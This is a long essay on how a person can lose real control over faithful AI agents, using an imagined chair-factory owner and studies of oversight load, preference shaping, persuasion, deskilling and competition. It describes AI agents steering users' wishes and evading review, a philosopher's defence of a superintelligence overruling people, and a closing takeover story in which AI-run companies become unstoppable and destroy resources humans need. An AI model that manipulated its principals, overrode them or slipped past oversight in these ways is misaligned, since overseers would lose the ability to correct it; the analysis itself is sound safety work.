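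Suppose a rich widow's will obliges a keeper to do whatever her dog wants. The dog no longer has to see the vet, and it doesn't depend on the keeper's goodwill, because a court would enforce the will. It has indirect control over nearly everything it cares about. Most people still wouldn't want to change places with it, partly because the dog can only want what it can think of. It can't wonder whether it would be happier in another country, or ask what the keeper is doing with the rest of the money. A person whose agents handled everything could gradually become like the dog if she stopped learning what else she might ask for. She would still get everything she wanted, but she would have lost some of her ability to set and change her goals.

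Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people, but he doubts that this would always be bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, whom nobody can remove from power, so anyone who hopes that God exists has a reason to reject part of the argument. He also imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to building it. If their own AI stopped them, it would dominate them, but the result would be better than if they went ahead. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He compares this power to stop them to parents' power over their children.

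Luck is defending an AI that overrules people, so his argument doesn't support the claim that people keep control. The AI that stops the attack is not a faithful agent. Luck also admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have that power. His example does show that other things, including the aliens' lives, can matter more than control.

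### Doing it oneself

Some of what people want is to do things themselves. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a forum post written in half an hour, claims that superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of catastrophe even if they were aligned, because invention, discovery and creation would pass beyond human reach and it matters that people achieve these things themselves. The post favours AI that amplifies human thinking while humans supply the will. It mostly expresses this value without arguing for it, but many people share it. The value is close to positive liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes in terms of acting to take control of one's life and realise one's fundamental purposes.

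The post points to a gap in the premise that faithful agents get people what they want. An agent can get the factory owner a good chair, but if she wants to *have made* a good chair, no agent can do that for her, because her own work is part of the goal. A faithful agent that understood this would order the wood and leave the rest to her. It could do less for a mathematician who wanted to be the first to prove a theorem, because even if it held back, someone else's agent might already have proved it.

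This doesn't extend to everything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of having an "athletic" ideal, in which people live well only if they achieve things through their own choices and effort. Sen denied it and pointed out that other people's choices can greatly help a person live as she would like. Pettit agrees that the ideal would be unattractive, and compares it to a holiday of early rising and hard walking on which nobody is allowed to lounge. People who want to be healthy don't usually want to perform their own operations. They leave surgery to surgeons, and much of public policy to elected governments, without feeling that they have lost control of their lives.

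This is probably the best reply to people who fear delegation itself, but it relies on arrangements that already protect patients and citizens. A patient can usually refuse an operation or find another surgeon. Pettit lists several ways citizens who do nothing can still influence a government. Officials may fear how these citizens will react if ignored, or activists may press the government on behalf of people like them. Rules may also expose politicians to the effects of their own laws, so that they lose out when the public does. This last method would not work on an AI agent that had nothing to lose, although it might work on the company that supplies the agent.

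People also delegate only one part of life at a time to surgeons and governments, and still make most of their other decisions themselves. The factory owner has delegated nearly all of her business at once. She can formally dismiss her agents, but her position is like the patient's only if she could do so without losing the factory.

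## How a person loses control of agents that serve her faithfully

The factory owner has the right to decide everything that happens in her factory, and none of her agents disputes it, yet she decides very little. Nobody has taken anything from her, so the explanation must lie in the difference between what she and her agents know when a decision comes up.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. People often have one without the other. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A country's president really controls only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes.

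In Aghion and Tirole's model, the difference comes from information. An agent searches through possible projects and recommends one, and the principal can always overrule him. To anyone who hasn't investigated, all the projects look alike, and at least one would do her serious harm, so she wouldn't pick one blindly. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent finds out with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because it may well suit her and she has no better way to choose. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal kind. The probability of this is:

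(1 − *E*)*e*

How much this costs her depends on how often they want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, her favourite project earns her *B*. The agent's favourite is the same project with probability α, and otherwise it earns her nothing. Her expected payoff is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of getting informed

Suppose the factory's buying agent always knows the market, so *e* = 1, and its choice matches the owner's 98% of the time. If she is informed about 90% of decisions, the agent settles the other 10%. Ignoring the effort of getting informed, she gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 99.8% of the best she could do. If she is informed about only 10% of decisions, the agent settles the other 90%, and she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 98.2%. Nearly all the real authority has moved to the agent, but she has lost only 1.6 percentage points. Once she counts the hours she no longer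 spends reading about timber, she may well be better off.

The model also explains why she would let this happen. The more faithful her agents are, the less reason she has to look at what they do. A small increase in *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her per unit. That would be half of *B* with an informed agent who agreed with her half the time, and it is 2% of *B* with the 98% agent. With an agent who always knew the market and always agreed with her, it would be zero, so she would do best never to check.

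This need not be a loss, since she may still have what Pettit calls indirect control. But α measures only how often the two agree, whatever the reason. Even a faithful agent will sometimes misread her, act on a wish she has since dropped, or settle a question she never thought about. Out of 1,000 decisions, the number that go against what she would have chosen rises from 2 to 18. The calculation treats these as equally important, but one of the eighteen might be a contract that commits the factory to stools for five years. She would need the information she has stopped collecting to find it.

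Aghion and Tirole give another reason for a boss to stay ignorant, but it probably doesn't apply to AI agents. In their model, a human subordinate puts in more effort if his boss rarely overrules him, so a firm does best by giving the boss slightly more people than she can supervise. An AI agent presumably searches just as hard either way. Even with human subordinates, it can help for a boss to get involved. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, describe how Steve Jobs asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box at Apple before he approved one. Apple's designers often said his interventions motivated them, because he kept the best parts of their work and threw out the worst. In Orzach and Quist's model, if a manager and an employee have similar interests and extra information is valuable, the manager can motivate the employee by finding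 out more. So if the owner knows things about chairs that her agents don't, her attention is worth more than Aghion and Tirole's formula suggests.

### When the agents are much faster

The company run by Aguirre's slow chief executive works 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, it does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. If the chair factory ran at that pace around the clock, the owner's Monday summary would have to cover 210 such weeks, or about four years.

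She could make the agents wait for her, but waiting costs money. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can hold up a proposal while she looks into it. She loses a day of the project's profit for each day of delay, and gains only if she discovers that she would have preferred something else. Suppose checking takes about a day and the agent agrees with her 98% of the time. She then gives up 98% of a day's profit for a 2% chance of improving all the days that remain. Ignoring interest, checking is worthwhile only if the project will run for more than 49 days, so she should check a five-year lease but approve a month's supply of varnish without checking. If the agent agreed with her only half the time, checking would be worthwhile for any project that ran for more than one day.

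Waiting is worse for the slow executive. If her agents stop in the evening to ask her a question and she answers at breakfast, they lose ten weeks of work. She may also have rivals who don't make their agents wait.

A factor of fifty is too high for a chair factory, where varnish takes hours to dry and timber arrives by lorry. It is more plausible in software or trading, where almost all the work happens on computers. But agents can make some of the factory's decisions that fast too. They could renegotiate every supply contract overnight, and the owner would find out only when the deliveries arrived.

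### When there is too much to read

A person can also fall behind agents that work at an ordinary pace if there is enough work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. It runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. If it handles forty an hour and she needs a minute to check each one, checking a day of its work takes her sixteen hours. If she reads one item in ten, she needs 96 minutes a day, but she misses about nine bad replies in ten even if she recognises every bad one she reads.

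More agents make this worse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has to divide her attention among her subordinates. If she can keep informed about at most 90% of one agent's decisions, and she divides her attention equally among nine agents, she will be informed about 10% of each one's. Managers call the number of people one person can supervise the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes.

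People who use coding agents already complain about the work of supervising them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to pick out 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. One user supervised the agent so closely that the work took several times longer than it would have without the agent. Mittal and colleagues then showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, who judged the more severe failures harder to notice.

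Those are the users' opinions, not a test of what they could notice, and people who post on Reddit may have had unusually bad experiences. A faithful agent would not produce some of the failures, such as misreporting what it had done. But if the users are right, an owner who judges her agents by the mistakes she notices will think they are safer than they are.

Someone who believes that mistakes are rare may also stop looking for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs that might contain a wrong figure, and could look up the source of any figure they doubted. When the reviewers knew the true error rate, 30%, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The misinformed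 reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but caused an average of 135 minutes of extra work later, based on the experiment's stated figure of 600 minutes per error.

The reviewers seem to have been language models, so this is weak evidence about people. They were able to find the errors, though, since whenever one looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Errors got through because the reviewer never looked up such a line, which is how Aghion and Tirole's principal behaves when she trusts her agent.

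### When she has no idea what to ask for

More time would not help the owner if she couldn't understand what she was reading. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers AI so capable that it has options no human could have thought of. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans serving ants instead. He writes short fictional memoirs by humans who try in various ways to do what the ants want, in terms the ants would recognise.

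In one memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears. They are loyal and good at the work, but they never study disease, which ants could not ask them to do, and an infection wipes out many of the colonies. In another, the humans study disease and identify the fungus responsible. But they may act only in ways that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies still die.

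Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In a third memoir, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed more of them on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. These humans are hardly faithful, but the ants could not have forbidden the farms, because ants have no concept of a farm.

The last memoir comes closest to describing a faithful agent. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members mean well, but their decision depends on human theories about ants, with very little input from the ants. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that understood spaceships would no longer be the same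 ants. A faithful agent does what its principal means by her instructions, but the ants could not have meant anything for the Council to follow.

Conitzer accepts that many people who work on AI alignment have more modest systems in mind. Perhaps AI will understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, and people with help could still take a useful part in decisions. He finds it hard to be confident that AI will stay within that limit, but the agents companies sell now do, so the ant problem in its full form is some way off.

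A milder version needs no superintelligence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, argues that a system that chooses which options to present, and how to describe the trade-offs, can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off every decision. Suppose the planning agent considers 400 production plans and shows the owner the three with the highest margins, all of which involve stools. She can choose freely among them, but she would have liked the fortieth plan, which kept the handmade chairs at a slightly lower profit, and she never thought to ask whether such a plan existed.

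### Orders that pass through several agents

The owner gives most of her orders to the planning agent, which passes them on to the others. A person who accepts someone's authority will carry out a range of instructions without thinking critically about them. Management theorists call this range the *zone of indifference*. Tomašev and colleagues say that for current AI systems, safety training and the system's standing instructions determine this range. An agent complies with any request that does not trigger one of its safeguards.

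This can do harm when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third. The owner might ask for lower costs, meaning less waste. The planning agent tells the buying agent to spend 8% less on wood. The buying agent asks a third agent to find a cheaper grade, and by summer the chairs have split. Each agent faithfully did what the one before it asked. If each hand-over preserves the meaning of an order 98% of the time, and nobody corrects the mistakes, an order will keep its meaning through five hand-overs about 90% of the time and through ten about 82%.

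Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a human. A buying agent that asked "Do you mean less waste or cheaper wood?" would have saved the chairs. But an owner who already has too much to read will not welcome more questions to answer.

A chain of delegation can also put blame on the wrong person. Suppose the owner has a floor supervisor approve every change the agents make to the shifts, and they send him sixty a day. One change gives a worker two shifts in a row, and she cuts her hand on a saw. The supervisor approved it, so people blame him, though he had no real chance of spotting the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. The supervisor's formal authority over the shifts mainly protected other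 people from blame.

Aghion and Tirole mention that legal scholars increasingly think liability should depend partly on real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries would be more liable for each of them than one with many. By that standard the supervisor bears little responsibility. Baum and colleagues argue that a principal must answer for what her agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. On their view the owner is responsible, even though she knew even less than the supervisor did.

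### Steering what one does not understand

People have always run things they don't understand. A health minister may have no medical training, and the owner of an airline may be unable to fly a plane. If they are in control, perhaps the factory owner is too.

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future in which people remain in charge of superintelligent AI, develops this reply through Alice, an imaginary chief executive who can't follow her company's research. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night preparing demonstrations that will show her what the research means for people and which decisions she needs to make. She only needs to know how the research affects the things she knows and cares about, much as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without being able to build one. The essay suggests that people go wrong when they direct an expert at the wrong level. Its example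 is a comedy sketch in which clients ask for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some drawn in green ink, when they should have discussed what they wanted the lines for.

The owner can stay in control without understanding everything, by leaving the varnish to her agents and keeping the decisions that matter to her. Aghion and Tirole also expect sensible principals to keep a decision when a lot depends on it or when they can't trust the agent with it.

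But a minister has help that the factory owner may not have. As Baum and colleagues point out, human subordinates absorb an organisation's purposes through training and working life, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. They think neither works reliably with an AI agent. A minister can also replace her officials. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agents far more expert than their principals can become difficult to monitor or override. It adds that a government that has replaced its human experts with AI may find the delegation hard to reverse, because it has lost the skills and already spent the money.

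Alice also has to work very hard. According to the essay, her AIs would do everything well for a long time if she stopped trying, but the system would eventually fail if everybody in her position did the same. So she has to keep working for almost no visible benefit from one year to the next. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with agents as good as Alice's would make very little effort. The essay shows that someone could steer agents she doesn't understand, but people may not do the work it takes.

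### Approvals, summaries and rules

The obvious way to keep real authority is to make agents stop at certain points and wait for permission. People seem to want this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about tasks ranging from travel booking to mental health support. It found that many were happy for AI to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. The survey recorded only stated preferences, however, and a final say might be only formal authority.

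In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched twenty computer science students use a real agent to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. The students wanted to approve the agent's work most for the email, with an average of 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trusted it least with that task, at 3.10. They did not react the same way to the assignment, although its stakes were higher, apparently because they could check the result themselves. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they thought it had done the job well. The study was small, and its participants were new to agents and worked with invented documents. But a more competent agent would not necessarily fix their complaint about being shown too late.

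Their preferences suggest that approval points are worth the trouble before actions that other people will see and nobody can undo. Baum and colleagues point out that adding one before every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The owner could let the agents go ahead with actions that she can undo and stop them afterwards if necessary, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because stopping a project has disadvantages, she will do it only when the project is bad enough to outweigh them, and she will put up with many smaller departures from what she wanted.

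An owner's approval gives her little control if she doesn't know what she is approving, but she doesn't have to know whether an order is the best one available. Aghion and Tirole note, in a variation on their model, that an uninformed principal can refuse any proposal until the agent has shown her that it is not one of the harmful ones. The owner could refuse to sign a contract until the buying agent had pointed out the clause that lets her cancel and the most she could lose. Checking these would take her a few minutes and would prevent the worst outcomes. This only works for facts she can verify, and the agent still chooses among all the harmless contracts.

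Summaries take less of her time than approvals, but the agent that writes them decides what she finds out. A second agent could write a competing summary, though she would then have twice as much to read. Or she could check a random sample of the work being summarized. *Counting the Bandages* recommends declaring a kind of task safe to leave unreviewed only after auditing about 3/*q* cases and finding no errors, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were *q*, that many audits would all find no errors only about 5% of the time. An owner who could accept one bad order in a hundred would need 300 clean audits, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. For one in a thousand, she would need 250 hours. She would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the agent.

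Baum and colleagues propose that the principal do more of her supervision before an agent starts. She would write down the rules, limits and values it must follow, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. After the agent has acted, she would inspect the records and its reasons, and revise the document. They base this partly on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of people who supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns for next time. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts, so they shift the effort to planning and learning.

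This approach suits broad purposes that an agent could miss while doing each small task well. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The factory owner could write that her workers' sleep matters more than a 1% gain in output, and that the agents must ask before they drop a product she has made for more than a year. Then she would have heard about the stools before the agents cleared half the workshop for them.

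She would have to think all this through before she knew what the agents were going to do, and her document could still fail. Baum and colleagues list four kinds of failure. She may leave out something that matters to her, someone may misstate her wishes when turning them into instructions for the agent, the agent may not comply, or she may inspect the results badly. The agent's faithfulness helps mainly with the third. Their account is philosophical, so how well such documents work in practice is still unknown.

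The owner also can't write a rule about something she has never imagined. She could tell the agents to ask before doing any new kind of thing, but even faithful agents would have to judge what she would count as new. If they were inventive, they would ask so many questions that she would again spend all day reading.

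## How agents change what people want and can do

A faithful agent follows its principal's current wishes. This standard works well as long as the agent doesn't shape those wishes. But the factory owner learns about her business from a summary her planning agent writes, so what she wants next month depends partly on what the agent tells her this month.

### How the owner came to like stools

One Monday the agent's summary correctly lists a 14% margin on stools and 9% on handmade chairs. The agent put margins first because the owner has asked about profits before, and it left out a letter from a customer who has kept the same chair for thirty years. The owner, who had no firm opinion about stools before reading the summary, now mildly favours them and tells the agent so.

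The agent accepts what she said and makes more stools. Two of her best chair-makers have little to do and leave for another firm. The remaining chairs take longer to make and cost more, so the next summary shows an even wider gap. She takes this as proof that she was right, and by autumn she thinks of herself as someone who makes stools.

The agent never lied, and at every step it did what she wanted at the time. But if the first summary had opened with the letter, she might have ended the year wanting to make more chairs, and the agent would have served that wish just as faithfully. So we can't tell whether the year went well for her from how faithfully the agent served her.

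People do form preferences in roughly this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often assemble their preferences as they go along. They like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even when the odds are identical. After choosing something, they tend to value it more, especially if their original preference was weak, as the owner's was. They also tend to stick with a failing plan once they have spent money on it. The way people are asked what they want affects the answer too, because they may rank the same options differently when they choose between them than when they put a price on each. So the agent could not avoid the problem just by asking the owner more questions.

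### Influence and manipulation

An adviser can't avoid influencing the person she advises. Even a one-page summary has to put something first, and leaving a fact out affects the reader as much as including it. But some influence is plainly wrong, and there are two common ways to identify it.

One way to judge an agent's influence on people is by its method. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Another way is by who benefits. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, holds that manipulation is not inherently unethical and should be judged by whose interests it serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example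 of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. If her vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may support her interests. If the nudge is mainly meant to satisfy her insurer's rules, it may be exploitation. The paper adds that current frameworks cannot reliably tell such cases apart.

A test that looks only at who benefits is too lenient on faithful agents, which would nearly always pass. For example, the planning agent might want the owner to approve a sensible loan and know that she panics about money late in the evening, so it sends the request at eleven at night with the overdraft in red. She benefits from the loan, but the agent used her panic to bypass her judgment. The test is also too harsh on a timber merchant who wants to sell her his oak and gives her honest reasons to buy it.

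For someone who wants to stay in control of her decisions, the method matters more. A useful check is whether the influence would still work if the agent explained what it was doing. The loan request would probably fail this check. The Monday summary would pass, because the agent could say that it put margins first since she usually asks about them, and she could ask to see customers' letters too. But every summary about stools would also pass, and she would still end up with a wish that the agent had helped to create. The agent would still have to decide whether to act on that wish.

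### Which wishes to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes mathematically how an agent can change the standard by which a person judges it. In the paper, θ is the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*<sub>θ</sub> is how she would score the agent's actions in that state. The agent can change θ, and so change *R*<sub>θ</sub>. If no single course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind she could reach, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose which state of mind to judge by.

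The obvious choice is her present wishes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if his AI shows him some, he will become a believer who wants more. He scores the first showing at −100, and once he believes, he scores each later one at +100. If a step without conspiracy theories counts as zero, then *H* showings in a row score:

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

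An AI that maximises the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive. A faithful agent would not set out to convert Bob, since he doesn't want it to. But if something it showed him by accident made him a believer, he would then want it to keep going.

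Serving only the wishes Bob had at the start would not solve this. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An agent that tries to serve what a person would want after reflection may still not know what to do, because its own actions can change what the person would want. Reflection might help the factory owner, who could decide, after a quiet weekend with the letter and the accounts, that she would rather make chairs. But it doesn't help Derek, whose case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet,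 he would dislike the life. He might reflect carefully now and still want to be a poet, then reflect just as carefully later and wish he had never started. By deciding whether to motivate him, the assistant would also decide which of these views he ended up with.

The agent could instead serve the wishes a person would have had without its influence. This standard protects Bob and would probably take the owner back to chairs, but it fails when the influence is good. Suppose the owner's buying agent tells her that the fumes from her usual varnish damage her workers' lungs, and she asks for a safer one. Without the agent she would never have found out, so by this standard it should keep buying the old varnish.

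It is also hard to say what she would have wanted without the agent, since she might have listened to a varnish salesman instead. Wishes formed without AI are not always free either. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to obey or speak up for themselves.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards. All of them either risk causing undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many settings the AI could not act at all. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it.

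An owner's present wishes are probably still the best guide to what her agent should do today. Under the alternatives, the agent would serve a version of her whom nobody can consult, which could give it an excuse to overrule her. But the way her wishes form then needs some protection, such as regular sources of information that the agent doesn't choose.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the study's four authors. The researchers counted a conversation as disempowering if it made someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers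 mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude itself rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and on a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, which was present in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

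Distorted beliefs often grew in a loop like the factory owner's, but faster. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on it. Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than made things up, which it did rarely.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average when users had made value judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their own values, which they often said they regretted. An owner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that her agent is helping her, and a company that trains its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse.

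The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed. They studied only one company's chatbot and assessed each conversation separately, so they would have missed the owner's change of mind about stools, which took months and during which no single conversation looked worrying.

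### How persuasive AI can be

Many of those users went looking for agreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also change the minds of people who weren't looking for it. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the policies, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses.

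The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People mostly could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p.

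Most of this wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after four and a half months. One short conversation apparently doesn't change most people for long. But the factory owner hears from her agents every week, and the experiments don't show whether repeated influence adds up. The AI in the experiments had also been instructed to persuade people. A faithful agent would have no such instructions from its owner, but the company behind it might want to add some.

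### Losing skills

Working with agents can also change what people are able to do. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always disempowering. Someone who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars and be no worse off. The loss matters when a person needs the skill to see her situation accurately or to act on her values. For example, if the owner can no longer tell dry timber from wet, she can't check whether her buying agent is doing its job.

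The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors' skills declined after they used AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

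A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After they stopped, their rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly different from their starting rate once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

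Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That recovery wouldn't help the factory owner, who never stops using her agents.

### Teachers, friends and markets

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. If AI takes over that work, one response is to give people a share of the profits so that they can still pay for what they want. Kulveit has objected that almost all purely economic remedies ignore where human preferences come from. The factory owner might have plenty of money, but if her agents had shaped her tastes, her spending would partly reflect their influence.

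The natural reply is that other people have always shaped what we want. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that education should train people's desires, and note that societies deliberately teach tolerance and try to make smokers want to quit. Friends pick up tastes from one another, and shops affect what people want through what they stock. If these influences don't take away people's control of their lives, it is hard to see why advice from a well-informed agent would.

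Not all influence is a loss of control, but an agent's influence might differ from a teacher's or a friend's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that advertising has to appeal broadly, while an AI can tailor its arguments to one person. It warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into its user's preferences. However, tailoring alone doesn't make an agent's influence different in kind, since an old friend also knows which arguments will work.

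A bigger difference is that the same agent can influence what someone wants, act on it and then report on how it went. A teacher who interests someone in furniture doesn't usually go on to run her factory and write her Monday summary. People also hear from many teachers, friends and shops, whose frequent disagreements help them notice when one is wrong. If the owner's friends, customers and suppliers all took advice from the same AI model as she did, asking them for a second opinion would help much less. If she had no independent way to check the agent's influence, it would be different in kind from a teacher's. For now, she can still go to the workshop and ask the remaining chair-makers what they think of the stools.

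## Competition between people who all have faithful agents

The owner's trips to the workshop take time, and she has competitors. Suppose one of them has a factory like hers, with equally capable and faithful agents. Each owner can review the agents' main decisions before they take effect, or let the agents go ahead. Reviewing is slow, so if only one owner does it, that owner will lose customers to the other's faster quotes. If both stop reviewing, neither gains customers from the other, and neither decides much any more.

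Suppose both owners score these outcomes the same way. Each gets 3 points if both review and 2 if neither does. If only one reviews, that owner gets 1 and the other gets 4. Whatever he does, she does better if she stops reviewing, because she gets 4 instead of 3 if he reviews and 2 instead of 1 if he doesn't. The same is true for him, so both stop and get 2 points instead of 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, and both owners can still instruct their own agents, but neither owner alone can bring about the result they would both prefer to this one.

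The result could change with different scores. If customers paid extra for chairs from a factory whose owner was closely involved, both owners would keep reviewing. The result therefore depends largely on how strong the pressure to stop reviewing is and whether the owners can make a deal.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this kind of pressure could lead to disaster. His main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff and even settle conflicts between employees. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it, because companies that don't automate fall behind.

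The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities form a "production web" with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, and the web needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

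People benefit at first because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies are also hard to take to court, because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers are better off, and they seem to be. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies, which no longer need to appease anyone, gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

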